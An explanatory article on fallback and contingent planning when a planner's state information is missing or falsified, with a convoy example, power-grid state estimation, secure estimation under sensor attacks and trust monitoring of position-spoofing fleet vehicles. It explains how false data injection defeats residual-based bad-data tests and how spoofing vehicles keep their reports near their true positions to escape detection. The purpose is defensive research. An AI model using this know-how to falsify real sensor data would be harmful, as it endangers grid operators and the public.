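# Fallback plans in automated planning when state information is missing, wrong or falsified

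## What a planner needs to know, and how that information goes wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Engineers use planners to schedule telescopes, route vehicles and run robots and spacecraft. The description can be wrong. If it lists a fallen bridge as standing, the planner can route trucks over it, however good its search is. A fallback plan is a second plan, prepared in advance in case the information behind the primary plan proves false or untrustworthy.

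### Facts, actions and a goal

Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, write a planning problem as a quadruple $\langle P, A, \varphi_I, G \rangle$. $P$ is a set of true-or-false facts, called state variables, such as whether a bridge is intact. A state gives every fact a value, so $n$ facts allow $2^n$ states. $A$ is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it changes; all other facts keep their values. $G$ lists what must be true at the end. The formula $\varphi_I$ describes the possible starting states. In classical planning, the simplest form, there is exactly one.

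Take a relief convoy that stands at its base and must reach a hospital within 9 hours. It has these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the junction | convoy at base | convoy at junction | 1 h |
| Take the bridge route | convoy at junction, bridge intact | convoy at hospital | 1 h |
| Take the ford route | convoy at junction, river low | convoy at hospital | 3 h |
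| Return to base | convoy at junction | convoy at base | 1 h |
| Take the highway | convoy at base | convoy at hospital | 6 h |
| Inspect the bridge | convoy at junction | convoy learns whether the bridge is intact | 0.5 h |
| Inspect the river | convoy at junction | convoy learns whether the river is low | 0.5 h |

The highway route does not depend on the state of the bridge or the river. According to reports received at the base, the bridge is intact and the river is low. The primary plan is therefore to drive to the junction and take the bridge route, arriving after 2 hours.

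Now suppose the bridge is down. The convoy drives to the junction as planned, but at hour 1 the next action's precondition is false. The planner's reasoning was sound but relied on a false report, and the plan has no instruction for this case. If only the river report is false, the primary plan still succeeds because none of its steps use the river, and possibly nobody notices the error. If both reports are false, the convoy is at the junction with neither crossing open.

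What happens when someone attempts an action on a false precondition depends on the model. Brafman and Shani leave the result undefined. In one of their test problems, a grid with monsters, entering a square has the precondition that the square is safe. The agent can therefore never walk into a monster, and the problem has no dead ends (states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal). They mention that dead ends appear in a more natural version without that precondition. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studies repair robots at a Moon base, assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts and leaves the world unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that fails to open a locked door, but would poorly describe a loaded truck on a cracked bridge deck.

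Classical planners rule out missing or wrong information by making three assumptions, which Pryor and Collins list in *Planning for Contingencies*: the planner has full knowledge of the initial conditions, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing in the world changes except through the planner's own actions. For the convoy, this means assuming that the reports are right, that driving to the junction will get it there, and that the river does not rise on the way.

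### True state, perceived state, belief state

The true state is the world as it is, and the perceived state is the description that the planner receives. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) illustrates how the two can differ with a father who plans an errand around a present that is at a particular post office. The father has to make the plan without being able to verify where the present is, although an all-knowing observer could.

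A planner that allows for such gaps keeps a belief state, which is the set of all states it considers possible. If it knows the convoy's position but has no information about the bridge or the river, the belief state has four members. If it simply accepts both reports, the belief state has one. Knowledge can then be defined exactly, and Brafman and Shani use this definition throughout. The planner knows a fact is true if it is true in every member of the belief state, knows it is false if it is false in every member, and otherwise does not know its value.

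After each observation, the planner discards from its set of possible states those that would have produced a different observation, and it carries the rest forward through the effects of the action. For this update, Brafman and Shani assume that observations are accurate, which ensures that the true state is never discarded. A false observation removes the true state, and later observations can't restore it because they only remove states. At best, a later correct reading may rule out every state still in the set, leaving it empty and revealing a contradiction.

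Formal work on planning often leaves out wrong beliefs. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) covers agents whose initial beliefs may differ from the truth, for instance when $p$ is true and the agent knows only that $p$ or $q$ holds. Sensing can fill that gap in knowledge, but the paper does not cover beliefs that conflict with observations and would need revision. Huang and colleagues define soundness, the property that wrong beliefs violate. Their robot marks each fact as true, false or undecided, and its knowledge state is sound when every decided entry agrees with the true state. A knowledge state with every fact undecided is therefore sound, even though it is useless for planning.

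If a planner has some idea how likely each state is, its belief state can include those probabilities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, defines the belief state as $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid H_t)$, the probability of state $s$ at time $t$ given the history $H_t$ of actions and observations so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each new observation. Conflicting observations make a state less likely instead of ruling it out, so a single wrong observation does less harm. However, the update still needs an estimate of how often each kind of observation is wrong, and that estimate can also be wrong.

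*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* distinguishes plan-time uncertainty from run-time uncertainty. An agent may not know in advance which of two situations it will end up in, but still be able to tell them apart once it is there. For example, nobody can see the bridge from the base, but the convoy can inspect it on reaching the junction. A contingent plan, which branches on what the convoy observes, can therefore do things that a conformant plan, which uses one fixed sequence of actions for every possible state, cannot.

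### Missing, outdated, mistaken and falsified values

A missing value is easier to handle than a wrong or falsified one. If no report about the bridge has come in, the belief state contains worlds with a bridge and worlds without one, and the true world is among them. The planner can list the unknown facts and schedule an inspection for any that matter.

An outdated value was once correct, such as a reading that the river was low this morning, before it rained. Huang and colleagues allow for facts that change without any action by the robot, such as the state of a circuit breaker. They assume that such changes happen at most a fixed number of times per run, and that telemetry reads all of these facts before every action, without penalty. The convoy's base has no telemetry on the river. A time stamp would help a little, since the planner could then treat any reading older than some limit as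 missing.

Mistaken values were wrong from the start but not deliberately falsified. Huang and colleagues describe a lunar outpost whose inventory lists a spare power module that turns out to be unserviceable. Planners also introduce mistakes when they record an action's intended effect as though it had occurred. For example, a gripper closes on nothing or a reset fails, but the planner still records success. To counter this, the lunar system compares each expected effect with sensor measurements and marks it verified, refuted or unverified. If an effect is unverified, the system resets the fact to undecided, even if the robot had settled it earlier. The robot's knowledge can therefore shrink as it works, which classical contingent planning does not provide for.

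A falsified value is an error that somebody chose, whether by editing a record or by spoofing a position signal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes an adversary who picks observations to drive the agent's belief as far as possible from the belief it would otherwise hold. The survey measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b^{\text{true}} \parallel b^{\text{adv}})$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows without limit as the falsified belief puts less probability on states that are likely under the true belief. According to the survey, a large divergence implies that the agent's best action changes, but this is not always true. A planner can be very wrong about a river and still choose the right action if its plan crosses by a bridge that is standing. An error is dangerous when it concerns a fact on which the choice of action depends. Accidental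 errors affect such facts some of the time, but an attacker who understands the plan will target them, so a test with random errors probably understates what deliberate falsification can do.

An outdated, mistaken or falsified value, unlike a missing one, gives the planner a definite but wrong entry and no reason to check it. A missing bridge report makes the belief state too large, whereas a false one makes it too small and excludes the true state. The planner can't detect this error from the belief state alone, because accurate reports also make it small.

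Huang and colleagues handle this problem by sorting information by source. They treat surveyed locations and navigation routes as trusted knowledge and put the inventory record in a separate store "bearing no assumed relation to truth". The planner may take working hypotheses from this store, but the store never changes what the robot counts as known. In effect, this turns every possibly false record into a missing value. The robot must therefore check more things, and the scheme still depends on the trusted information being correct. If the survey put a power unit in the wrong place, the knowledge state would be unsound from the start.

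### When one cause falsifies several values

Common-cause corruption is a single fault or attack that falsifies several state variables at once. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines common cause failures as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause, and adds that they make redundancy less effective. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, counts an event as a common cause failure only if two or more components fail or are degraded through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, close enough together in time to put the success of the mission in doubt. The failures must also occur within the defined boundary of the component. These definitions concern hardware, but they carry over easily to state variables.

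The same two messages can justify very different levels of confidence, depending on where they come from. Suppose a planner gives a bridge a 50% chance of being intact, then receives two messages saying that it is, each from a source that is right 90% of the time whether or not the bridge is intact. If the sources err independently, the probability rises to almost 99% (odds of 81 to 1). If both messages are based on the same photograph, the second adds nothing and the probability is 90%. If an opponent controls the channel and would send the same messages either way, they carry no information and the probability stays at 50%.

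The same reasoning applies to reports about different facts. If the bridge report and the river report are each false one time in ten, both are false one time in a hundred when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when a single cause produces every error. For the convoy, that cause need not be an attacker. A flood upstream, after the reports went out, could wash away the bridge and also raise the river at the ford, which is the obvious substitute for the bridge.

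### Preparing a fallback, or replanning after a failure

One response to these problems is replanning, which means preparing no fallback and making a new plan when something goes wrong. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe one of the simplest forms in *FF-Replan*. Their program takes a problem in which actions have chance outcomes, removes the probabilities, and plans as though the outcomes were certain. It follows the plan until it meets an unexpected state, then plans again from there. It won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, where most entrants used methods that reason about probabilities explicitly.

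Replanning did well on problems such as stacking blocks and moving boxes, where a failed action changes little and a new plan is easy to make. On three sets of problems with dead ends, both versions of the program failed most of their trials. Replanning can still work on some problems with dead ends, however. On one of those three sets, with exploding blocks, every other planner failed completely. In problems from the 2006 competition, the program did best on three of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues found that this was partly because many instances needed no particular care.

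If anything, these results overstate how well replanning copes with false information, because the competition server sent the planner the true state after every action. A planner that gets its states from a bad record will keep using the same false fact however often it replans. Given the same two reports at the base, the convoy's planner would choose the bridge every time.

There are still good reasons to replan. Brafman and Shani point out that a complete plan for every possible observation can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Their own planner picks one possible state, plans as if it were the true one, and replans when an observation contradicts it. They prove that an idealized version reaches any reachable goal, given certain assumptions about how the states connect. Pryor and Collins, whose program does plan everything in advance, admit that this can be very inefficient.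 To open a combination safe, their program needs a separate branch for each combination, when it would be simpler to find out the combination and then plan the rest. Planning in advance also covers only the possibilities someone has thought of, and Pryor and Collins assume that their program has a complete list of the sources of uncertainty and their outcomes.

Replanning cannot recover an option that is already lost. Pryor and Collins give the example of a person who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves the umbrella at home. If it then rains, replanning cannot supply the umbrella. They accept that ignoring uncertainty may be worthwhile when the uncertainty is small or recovery is easy, but warn that even gathering information can change the world and put the goal out of reach if one acts before having a workable plan. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial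 that starts from a planetary rover's problems, list processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as the limits of replanning. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, say that unavoidable dead ends are common in probabilistic problems where actions may fail or resources are limited.

Time is such a resource, and it runs down even if nobody does anything. The lunar robot sometimes needs permission from Earth, and Earth sets below the horizon. Huang and colleagues therefore give each request a latest starting time, which is the moment Earth sets minus the time a reply takes (about five minutes in their example). The convoy's deadline for taking the highway is calculated the same way. It must reach the hospital by hour 9 and the drive takes 6 hours, so it must leave by hour 3. If it waits at the base until hour 3.5 for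 better news about the bridge, it can no longer reach the hospital in time by the highway, even though the road is still open.

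## Finding false information and planning without it

A planner that replans from a false record will repeat its mistake, so it must find the false entry first. It can compare a report with what a model of the world predicts, or with a second source that does not share the first one's faults. It can also act on the report and check the result. It then keeps using the source, marks it as doubtful until more evidence comes in, or excludes it.

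Excluding a report that the bridge is intact leaves the bridge's state unknown and does not imply that the bridge is down. The planner then has a missing value instead of a possibly false one, which is easier to handle.

### Comparing readings with a model

A power grid's control centre estimates the grid's state from meter readings, and at any time some of the meters are faulty. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes the usual test for bad readings and shows how to defeat it.

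The test starts from the equation $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the list of $n$ state variables, $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings and $e$ is the meter error. The matrix $H$, which depends on the layout of the grid, converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would show. The control centre computes the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. The residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the actual readings and those the model predicts. If its length $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the control centre assumes that at least one reading is bad.

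The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operators will accept. If meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared length of the suitably scaled residual follows a chi-square distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. Operators can read the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate from a table.

Suppose three gauges measure the river at the convoy's ford, each with a typical error of 0.1 m, and they show 0.5 m, 0.5 m and 1.4 m. The best estimate is the average, 0.8 m, and the residuals are −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. Dividing each residual by 0.1, squaring the results and adding them gives 54, far above the 5% threshold of about 6. The usual next step is to remove the reading with the largest residual and repeat the test. This removes the third gauge's reading. The other two agree, so the planner concludes that the river is 0.5 m deep and that trucks can cross.

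This is correct if the third gauge was broken, but if somebody falsified the first two, the river is at 1.4 m and the procedure has discarded the only accurate gauge. Power engineers knew about this problem and had developed more elaborate ways of identifying bad readings. But those methods all still relied on the residual to decide whether anything was wrong, and Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker can falsify readings without changing the residual.

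The attacker chooses an error $c$ to introduce into the estimated state, and adds $Hc$ to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would change if the state had really moved by $c$. The estimate therefore moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is the same as the old one:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

At the ford, the attacker would lower the readings of all three gauges by 0.9 m. If the river is at 1.4 m, every gauge then shows 0.5 m and the residual is zero. A stricter threshold would not help, because the residual measures only disagreement between the gauges. The same error can happen by accident, for instance if a surveyor sets all three gauges against the same wrong benchmark.

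An attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ meters can always construct such an error. With three gauges and one river level, that means all three gauges. In a power grid it can take far fewer, because each reading depends on only a few state variables. In a simulated test grid with 1,122 meters, 10 compromised meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into a chosen variable. An attacker who only wanted to introduce some undetected error, and could choose where, needed four meters.

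An attacker who cannot choose the meters is less likely to succeed. With a random 30% of the meters, the chance of finding an undetectable error was about 0.6 in that grid and 0.1 in a smaller one. The attacker must also know $H$ and change the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues admit that these are strong requirements, and they tested only a simplified linear model of power flow. Their result still shows that a residual test can miss false readings, because it detects only readings that are inconsistent with each other.

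### How many sensors can be false

A majority vote among three gauges can correct for one false gauge but not two. Secure state estimation, the study of how to recover a system's state when a few unknown sensors are false, generalizes this limit. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) assume that an attacker controls at most $q$ of $p$ sensors, always the same ones, and can make them show any value.

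Take two different states and count the sensors whose readings would ever differ between them. If there are only $2q$, the attacker can take over half of these and set them to match the wrong state. Now $q$ sensors support one state and $q$ support the other, and the planner has no way to tell which half is false. Recovery therefore requires every pair of states to differ on more than $2q$ sensors. If the state evolves as $x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}$ and accurate sensors show $Cx^{(t)}$, the condition for recovery from $T$ rounds of readings is

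$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0.$$

In this formula $z$ is the difference between two starting states, and $\mathrm{supp}$ lists the sensors on which that difference shows up.

It follows that false sensors must always make up less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all systems with $p$ sensors the limit is $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$, which is one sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and ordinary equipment can easily be an exception.

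A truck that moves at constant speed and carries two position sensors and a speedometer cannot tolerate even one false sensor. Two states with the same speed but different positions give different readings on only the two position sensors, and if those sensors disagree, the speedometer can't show which one is right. If a third position sensor replaces the speedometer, the truck can tolerate one false sensor. Any two states then give different readings on all three sensors, since a difference in speed leads to different positions later. The truck has three sensors in both cases, but its tolerance for false ones depends on how many bear on the fact that the plan relies on.

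In a system with $n$ state variables, collecting readings for more than $n$ rounds does not increase the number of false sensors that the system can tolerate. The exact method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster method, but it can never correct more false sensors than the exact one.

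The limit also assumes that an attacker has to take over sensors one at a time. If all three river gauges report over the same radio link, an attacker who controls the link can falsify all three readings, so the gauges should count as one sensor. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their model does not distinguish an attack on a sensor from an attack on its communication link.

### Acting when several states remain plausible

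A planner may have to act even when too many sensors are false for it to recover the state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. Let $p$ be the number of sensors and $s$ the largest number that an attacker might control. A state is plausible if it agrees with the readings of at least $p - s$ sensors. If the remaining sensors can still determine the state after any $2s$ are removed, only the true state is plausible. If they can do so after any $s$ are removed, but not after any $2s$, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many. With less redundancy, there may be infinitely many.

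With the gauge readings of 0.5 m, 0.5 m and 1.4 m, the result depends entirely on $s$ (ignoring small measurement errors):

| Most gauges that could be false | Plausible river levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, so the assumption is wrong |
| 1 | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m or 1.4 m |
| 3 | any level |

The readings rule out the first row but can't be used to choose among the others. A planner that assumes at most one false gauge will send trucks through the ford, and if two gauges were false, the trucks will meet 1.4 m of water. The choice of $s$ must therefore be based on knowledge of the sensors and of who could reach them. Majority voting amounts to choosing the second row. Tan and colleagues warn that under a severe attack, the state with the most votes may be the attacker's fake.

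The set of plausible states is a belief state, and Tan and colleagues use it much as a conformant planner would. Their safety filter changes the action an ordinary controller proposes as little as possible, while ensuring that the action reduces the safety margin by at most a fixed fraction in every plausible state. The margin therefore never falls below zero. In the convoy example, if two gauges might be false, the same reasoning rules out the ford but allows the highway, and the convoy doesn't have to find out which gauges were wrong.

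Finding the plausible states can take a lot of computing, because the simplest method tries every combination of sensors that might be sound. With 20 sensors, up to 5 of which are false, there are 15,504 combinations. Tan and colleagues avoid this by computing a bound that covers all plausible states at once, but this sometimes makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the approach to nonlinear systems and test it on a simulated wheeled vehicle. For each combination of sensors, the program estimates a past state, runs it forward through the model and checks whether the result matches the readings. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can produce false readings that pass this check, so the program compares estimates from different groups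 of sensors. The safety guarantee also requires an action that is safe in every plausible state, and at times there may be none. For example, a vehicle that can't stop in time has no safe action if an obstacle lies to the left in one plausible state and to the right in another.

The larger the set of plausible states, the more likely it is that no action is safe in all of them. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes an algorithm whose set of possible states contains the true state even when an attacker controls all sensors but one. But the paper establishes that the set stays limited in size only when fewer than half of the sensors are false. With more false sensors, the set could grow too large to be useful for planning, even though it still contains the true state.

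### Vehicles that report false positions

The methods above judge sources by their readings, but a fleet dispatcher can also judge vehicles by whether they do their jobs. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence to decide which vehicles the planner may rely on.

In their simulation, a central server assigns vehicles to trip requests. The server has only the perceived state, which includes the positions that vehicles report, but their true positions determine which vehicles arrive. The basic policy matches vehicles to requests to minimize travel and revises the matches as conditions change. A hostile vehicle falsely reports that it is already at a pickup point, is assigned the request and never serves it, so the request may expire. The hostile vehicles coordinate, and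 they prefer requests that an honest vehicle has almost reached, because taking those wastes the most driving. They also limit how far their reported positions stray from their true ones, to make detection harder. The experiments mostly used limits of 10% and 50% of the longest travel time across the road network.

Position trust is a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable a vehicle's reported position seems. Francos and colleagues calibrated it with two sets of GPS recordings from real vehicles. One has about 158,000 normal and spoofed observations from an aircraft, and the other has about 62,000 normal and 6,900 spoofed observations from ground vehicles. The stealthier attacks produced scores closer to those of honest vehicles. In the routing simulation, a vehicle's scores tend to be lower the farther its reported position is from a reference position. The monitor averages each vehicle's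 scores over 67 one-minute steps. It classifies the vehicle as adversarial if the average is below about 0.67 and as cooperative if it is above about 0.76.

Behavioural trust depends on what happens to requests. Each vehicle starts with one point for good conduct and one for bad. It earns 0.25 good points for each completed pickup. If a request expires, the last vehicle assigned to it gets 0.25 bad points. So does any vehicle that the server predicted would reach the request before it ended but that did not make the pickup. A vehicle's trust score is the share of its points that are good. A vehicle counts as adversarial when its score is at most 0.1 and the statistical confidence is high enough.

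The monitor then classifies each vehicle as adversarial if either kind of evidence marks it as such, cooperative if both kinds clear it, and suspect otherwise. The server permanently removes adversarial vehicles from the state it plans with and cancels their assignments, but keeps suspect vehicles in the plan.

Francos and colleagues tested both the basic matching policy and rollout, a form of lookahead planning, on this filtered state. For each vehicle in turn, rollout simulates the next $H$ minutes for each available action under many samples of future demand, with the basic policy making all later decisions. It then picks the action with the lowest average cost. This normally improves on the basic policy, but it depends on the simulated vehicles behaving like the real ones. If a hostile vehicle is still in the plan, its simulations will include pickups that never happen.

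### What happened to the fleet

The simulated district covers a radius of 1,500 m around San Francisco's financial district, with 1,026 intersections and 2,300 one-way road segments. Historical taxi records supply the pattern of demand. Most experiments used 35 cooperative vehicles, the smallest fleet that counts as stable without attackers. Each experiment ran for 2,880 one-minute steps, or two simulated days, and the results are averages over 100 samples of demand.

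With no monitor, a single hostile vehicle destabilized the fleet under the basic policy. It was added to the 35 honest vehicles, so the fleet did worse with it than it would have done without it. This also happened when the attacker kept its false positions within a loose enough limit.

To "destabilize" a policy here means to make its long-run average cost infinite, where the cost at each step is the number of waiting requests plus all cancellations so far. Even one cancellation a day, continued forever, would make a fleet unstable. It makes sense to count cancellations because a dispatcher who watched only the queue could miss the attack. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025), which studies the same kind of attack, shows that the backlog can stay bounded while cancellations continue, because expired requests leave the queue. Instability in this sense need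 not mean that service collapses, and two simulated days of rising cost are evidence of long-run instability but not proof.

With the monitor on, position trust detected large falsifications early. Behavioural trust was slower but detected vehicles whose reported positions stayed close to their true ones. Using both gave the lowest cost and left the fewest hostile vehicles in the fleet. The monitor wrongly removed few honest vehicles, and none when it used behavioural trust alone.

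Without the monitor, rollout kept planning around pickups that never happened, and cancellations continued to accumulate. Removing the hostile vehicles corrected the planner's information about the fleet, but with a horizon of 10 minutes, rollout could remain unstable even with monitoring. In the cases Francos and colleagues tested, it recovered with horizons of 20 minutes or more. Even then, its total cost was sometimes higher than the basic policy's, because the total included cancellations from before the removal.

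In a further test with 49 cooperative vehicles, one hostile vehicle and a 30-minute horizon, rollout again beat the monitored basic policy, with fewer waiting requests, fewer cancellations and a lower cost. Francos and colleagues attribute this partly to spare vehicles clearing the backlog that builds up before detection. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one configuration with a large fleet, a long horizon and a single attacker, so it does not show how much spare capacity a fleet would need against several attackers.

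### Detection delay, wrong exclusions and the reference

The monitor's rules set a minimum detection delay. Position trust cannot classify any vehicle until its 67-minute window is full. A vehicle that never makes a pickup needs 32 penalties before its behavioural score falls to 0.1. Each request can add at most two, so the vehicle must spoil at least 16 requests first. A fleet that serves requests for days can tolerate these delays, but the convoy could not, since after 67 minutes it would already have left the junction for the bridge. It also makes the crossing only once, so there would be no earlier outcomes to learn from.

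Making the monitor quicker would produce more false alarms. A residual test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every minute for two simulated days, would give about 144 false alarms for an honest source. Averaging over a window reduces them, and it works well in the simulation because the monitor draws an independent score every minute. Averaging helps less when errors persist, as real GPS errors can while a vehicle stands between tall buildings.

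The scoring rule can also penalize honest vehicles for the attack. Suppose an honest vehicle is two minutes from a pickup when a hostile one claims to be there already, and the server reassigns the request. If the request later expires, the honest vehicle is penalized too, because the server had predicted that it would arrive in time. Its other pickups protect it, since the score reaches 0.1 only when bad points outnumber good ones by nine to one. But this tolerance also protects a hostile vehicle that completes one trip for every nine penalties. It will never reach the threshold, and would at worst remain a suspect that the server keeps using. Francos and colleagues did not test such partly compliant attackers and leave them for future work.

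Wrongly excluding a vehicle does the most harm when the fleet has no spare capacity. If a fleet of 35 needs all 35, losing even one honest vehicle can make service unstable, and this system removes vehicles permanently. Congestion or a hardware fault can cause the same missed pickups as an attack. Francos and colleagues suggest gentler responses, such as temporary quarantine, lower priority for assignments or readmission after further evidence.

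Another option is to keep enough spare capacity that the dispatcher doesn't need to identify which vehicles are causing delays. *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (2025) calculates how large a fleet must be to remain stable when up to a given share of its vehicles cause delays. The result assumes a limit on how long each vehicle can delay, so it doesn't cover vehicles that never turn up.

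The hardest requirement to meet is probably a reliable reference position. Position trust depends on how far the reported position is from the reference, which in the simulation was the vehicle's true position. A real dispatcher would need another source, with faults independent of those in the vehicle's reports. A second GPS receiver on the same vehicle would not work, because one spoofing signal could shift both so that their positions agreed, and the vehicle would score as if it were honest. Behavioural trust doesn't need a reference position, but it does need a reliable record of pickups, so an attacker who could forge those records could earn trust. The study also leaves out attacks on the central monitor.

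## Plans with branches for different states of the world

If a planner routing a convoy stops trusting a report about a bridge, it must allow for the bridge being either intact or fallen. It can look for a single course of action that works in both cases, or make a plan with a branch for each and have the convoy choose between them based on what it observes on the way. A branching plan often gets the convoy to its destination sooner, but it is larger and harder to compute, and it depends on accurate observations to select the right branch.

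### Four ways to write a fallback down

The convoy's conformant plan, a fixed sequence without observations, is to take the highway. It has no trigger, so a false report about either crossing can't affect it. Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, notes that such plans are simple to store and execute. But many problems have no conformant plan. If there were no highway and the convoy knew only that one of the two crossings was open, it could inspect the bridge and then choose, but no fixed sequence would work in every case.

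A contingent plan is a tree, with one sequence of actions up to an observation and then a separate branch for each result. With ten yes-or-no observations on every path, the tree has 1,024 endings. Many of these may be identical. For example, a convoy that reaches the hospital unloads there whichever road it took. Pryor and Collins considered letting such branches merge again, but every method they looked at seemed to complicate the planning. Online replanners avoid storing the tree by working out a branch only when they reach it.

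A policy assigns an action to each belief state, so it needs only one entry for all observation histories that lead to the same belief state. But there are far more belief states than states. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ belief states, where each belief state is a set of possible states.

Pollock's *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* describes a planning problem that people find easy. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. Removing a block earns $100, pressing a button costs $2 and looking at the table costs $1. With 300 chances to press, the best plan is to press every button once and never look. But a planner that works through belief states faces more than $301^{300}$ of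 them, or about $10^{744}$. Pollock suggests building such plans from small pieces, one for each block, but argues that existing planners of that type also have faults.

The fourth form is a primary plan with attached branches, each with its own trigger. Pollock points out that these need not be forks. A plan can include a step that the convoy performs only under some condition, such as refuelling if the tank is low, and then continue as before. (K-resilient plans, the subject of the next section, guard against failed actions instead of false facts.)

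### How hard each kind of plan is to find

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compares planning problems by how hard it is to decide whether any plan exists. The measure is how fast the necessary time or memory grows, in the worst case, with the length of the problem's description. These results are for plans that are certain to reach the goal:

| Planning problem | Worst-case growth | Complexity class |
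|---|---|---|
| Known starting state, predictable actions | polynomial memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, state fully observable | exponential time | EXP-complete |
| No observations (conformant plan) | exponential memory | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Partial observations (contingent plan) | doubly exponential time | 2-EXP-complete |

Planning is harder without full observation because the planner has to reason about sets of states, which exponentially increases the memory it needs. Branches add to the difficulty because the planner must find a way to succeed after every possible result.

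If a plan only has to succeed with some probability below 1, and the planner can't observe the full state, no algorithm can always decide whether such a plan exists. A longer plan might always raise the probability, so there is no length at which the search can safely stop. Limiting the plan's length makes the problem decidable.

Limiting the number of branches makes plans simpler but not easier to find. Bonet proves that when the agent can observe the full state at each branch point, deciding whether a plan with at most $k$ branch points exists is EXPSPACE-complete, as it is for conformant plans. With unlimited branches, the problem needs only exponential time, which researchers believe, but have not proved, is less demanding. The problems differ because a planner with unlimited observations can treat each state separately, while one with few must choose actions for stretches where it doesn't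 know the state.

### Decisions as steps in the plan

Cassandra, a planning program that Pryor and Collins described in 1996, works backwards from the goal. To get the convoy to the hospital, it might choose the bridge route, which requires the convoy to be at the junction and the bridge to be intact. Cassandra treats the starting conditions as effects of an imaginary first action. "Bridge intact" and "bridge down" are then two possible effects of that action, and the program cannot determine in advance which will occur.

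Once the plan relies on an uncertain effect, Cassandra treats the plan so far as the branch for the outcome that produces that effect. For each other outcome, it copies the original goal and plans for it from scratch. It labels the steps with the outcomes in which the convoy must perform them and those in which it must not. If the bridge is down, Cassandra might choose the ford. That route depends on the river level, which is also uncertain, so Cassandra makes another copy of the goal for the case where the bridge is down and the river is high, and plans to use the highway.

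For each source of uncertainty, Cassandra also adds a decision step, which holds rules such as "if the bridge is intact, follow the bridge branch". The convoy must know whether the bridge is intact to apply this rule, so Cassandra makes that knowledge a precondition of the decision step and plans for it like any other goal. The convoy can get the knowledge by inspecting the bridge, but it must be at the junction to do so, so the plan has it drive there first. Because the inspection and the decision are separate steps, one inspection can serve several decisions.

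Some tests would spoil the plan. In one of Pryor and Collins's examples, dropping a package would reveal whether it contained a bomb, but would set the bomb off if there was one.

A rule normally checks only the facts that its branch relies on, which keeps the number of inspections down, but sometimes those checks are not enough. In another example, an agent kicks a locked door, which breaks either the lock or the agent's foot. The fallback is to pick the lock. Picking a lock doesn't require a broken foot, so the fallback's rule has no condition at first. But it does require an intact lock, which the kick may have destroyed, so Cassandra adds that condition. Any fallback can have this problem if the primary plan damages or uses up something the fallback needs.

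Cassandra produces no plan if the goal is unreachable in even one outcome. Pryor and Collins admit that their implementation was too slow for practical use, and they conjecture but do not prove that its plans are always correct.

The program also can't use probabilities, so it can't tell when a branch is worth having. The highway alone always succeeds, and a search that penalizes branches would choose it. Pryor and Collins describe a gambler who needs $50 and could ask a friend or rob a shop. Even if the robbery were certain to work, asking the friend first would be better. A planner has to compare the drawbacks of each option to prefer that plan.

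### The convoy's plan, solved

In the contingent plan, the convoy first drives to the junction and inspects the bridge, finishing at hour 1.5. If the bridge is intact, the convoy crosses it and arrives after 2.5 hours. If the bridge is down, the convoy inspects the river until hour 2. If the river is low, it takes the ford and arrives after 5 hours. Otherwise it returns to base at hour 3 and takes the highway, arriving after 9 hours. That is exactly the deadline, so any delay on this branch makes the convoy late.

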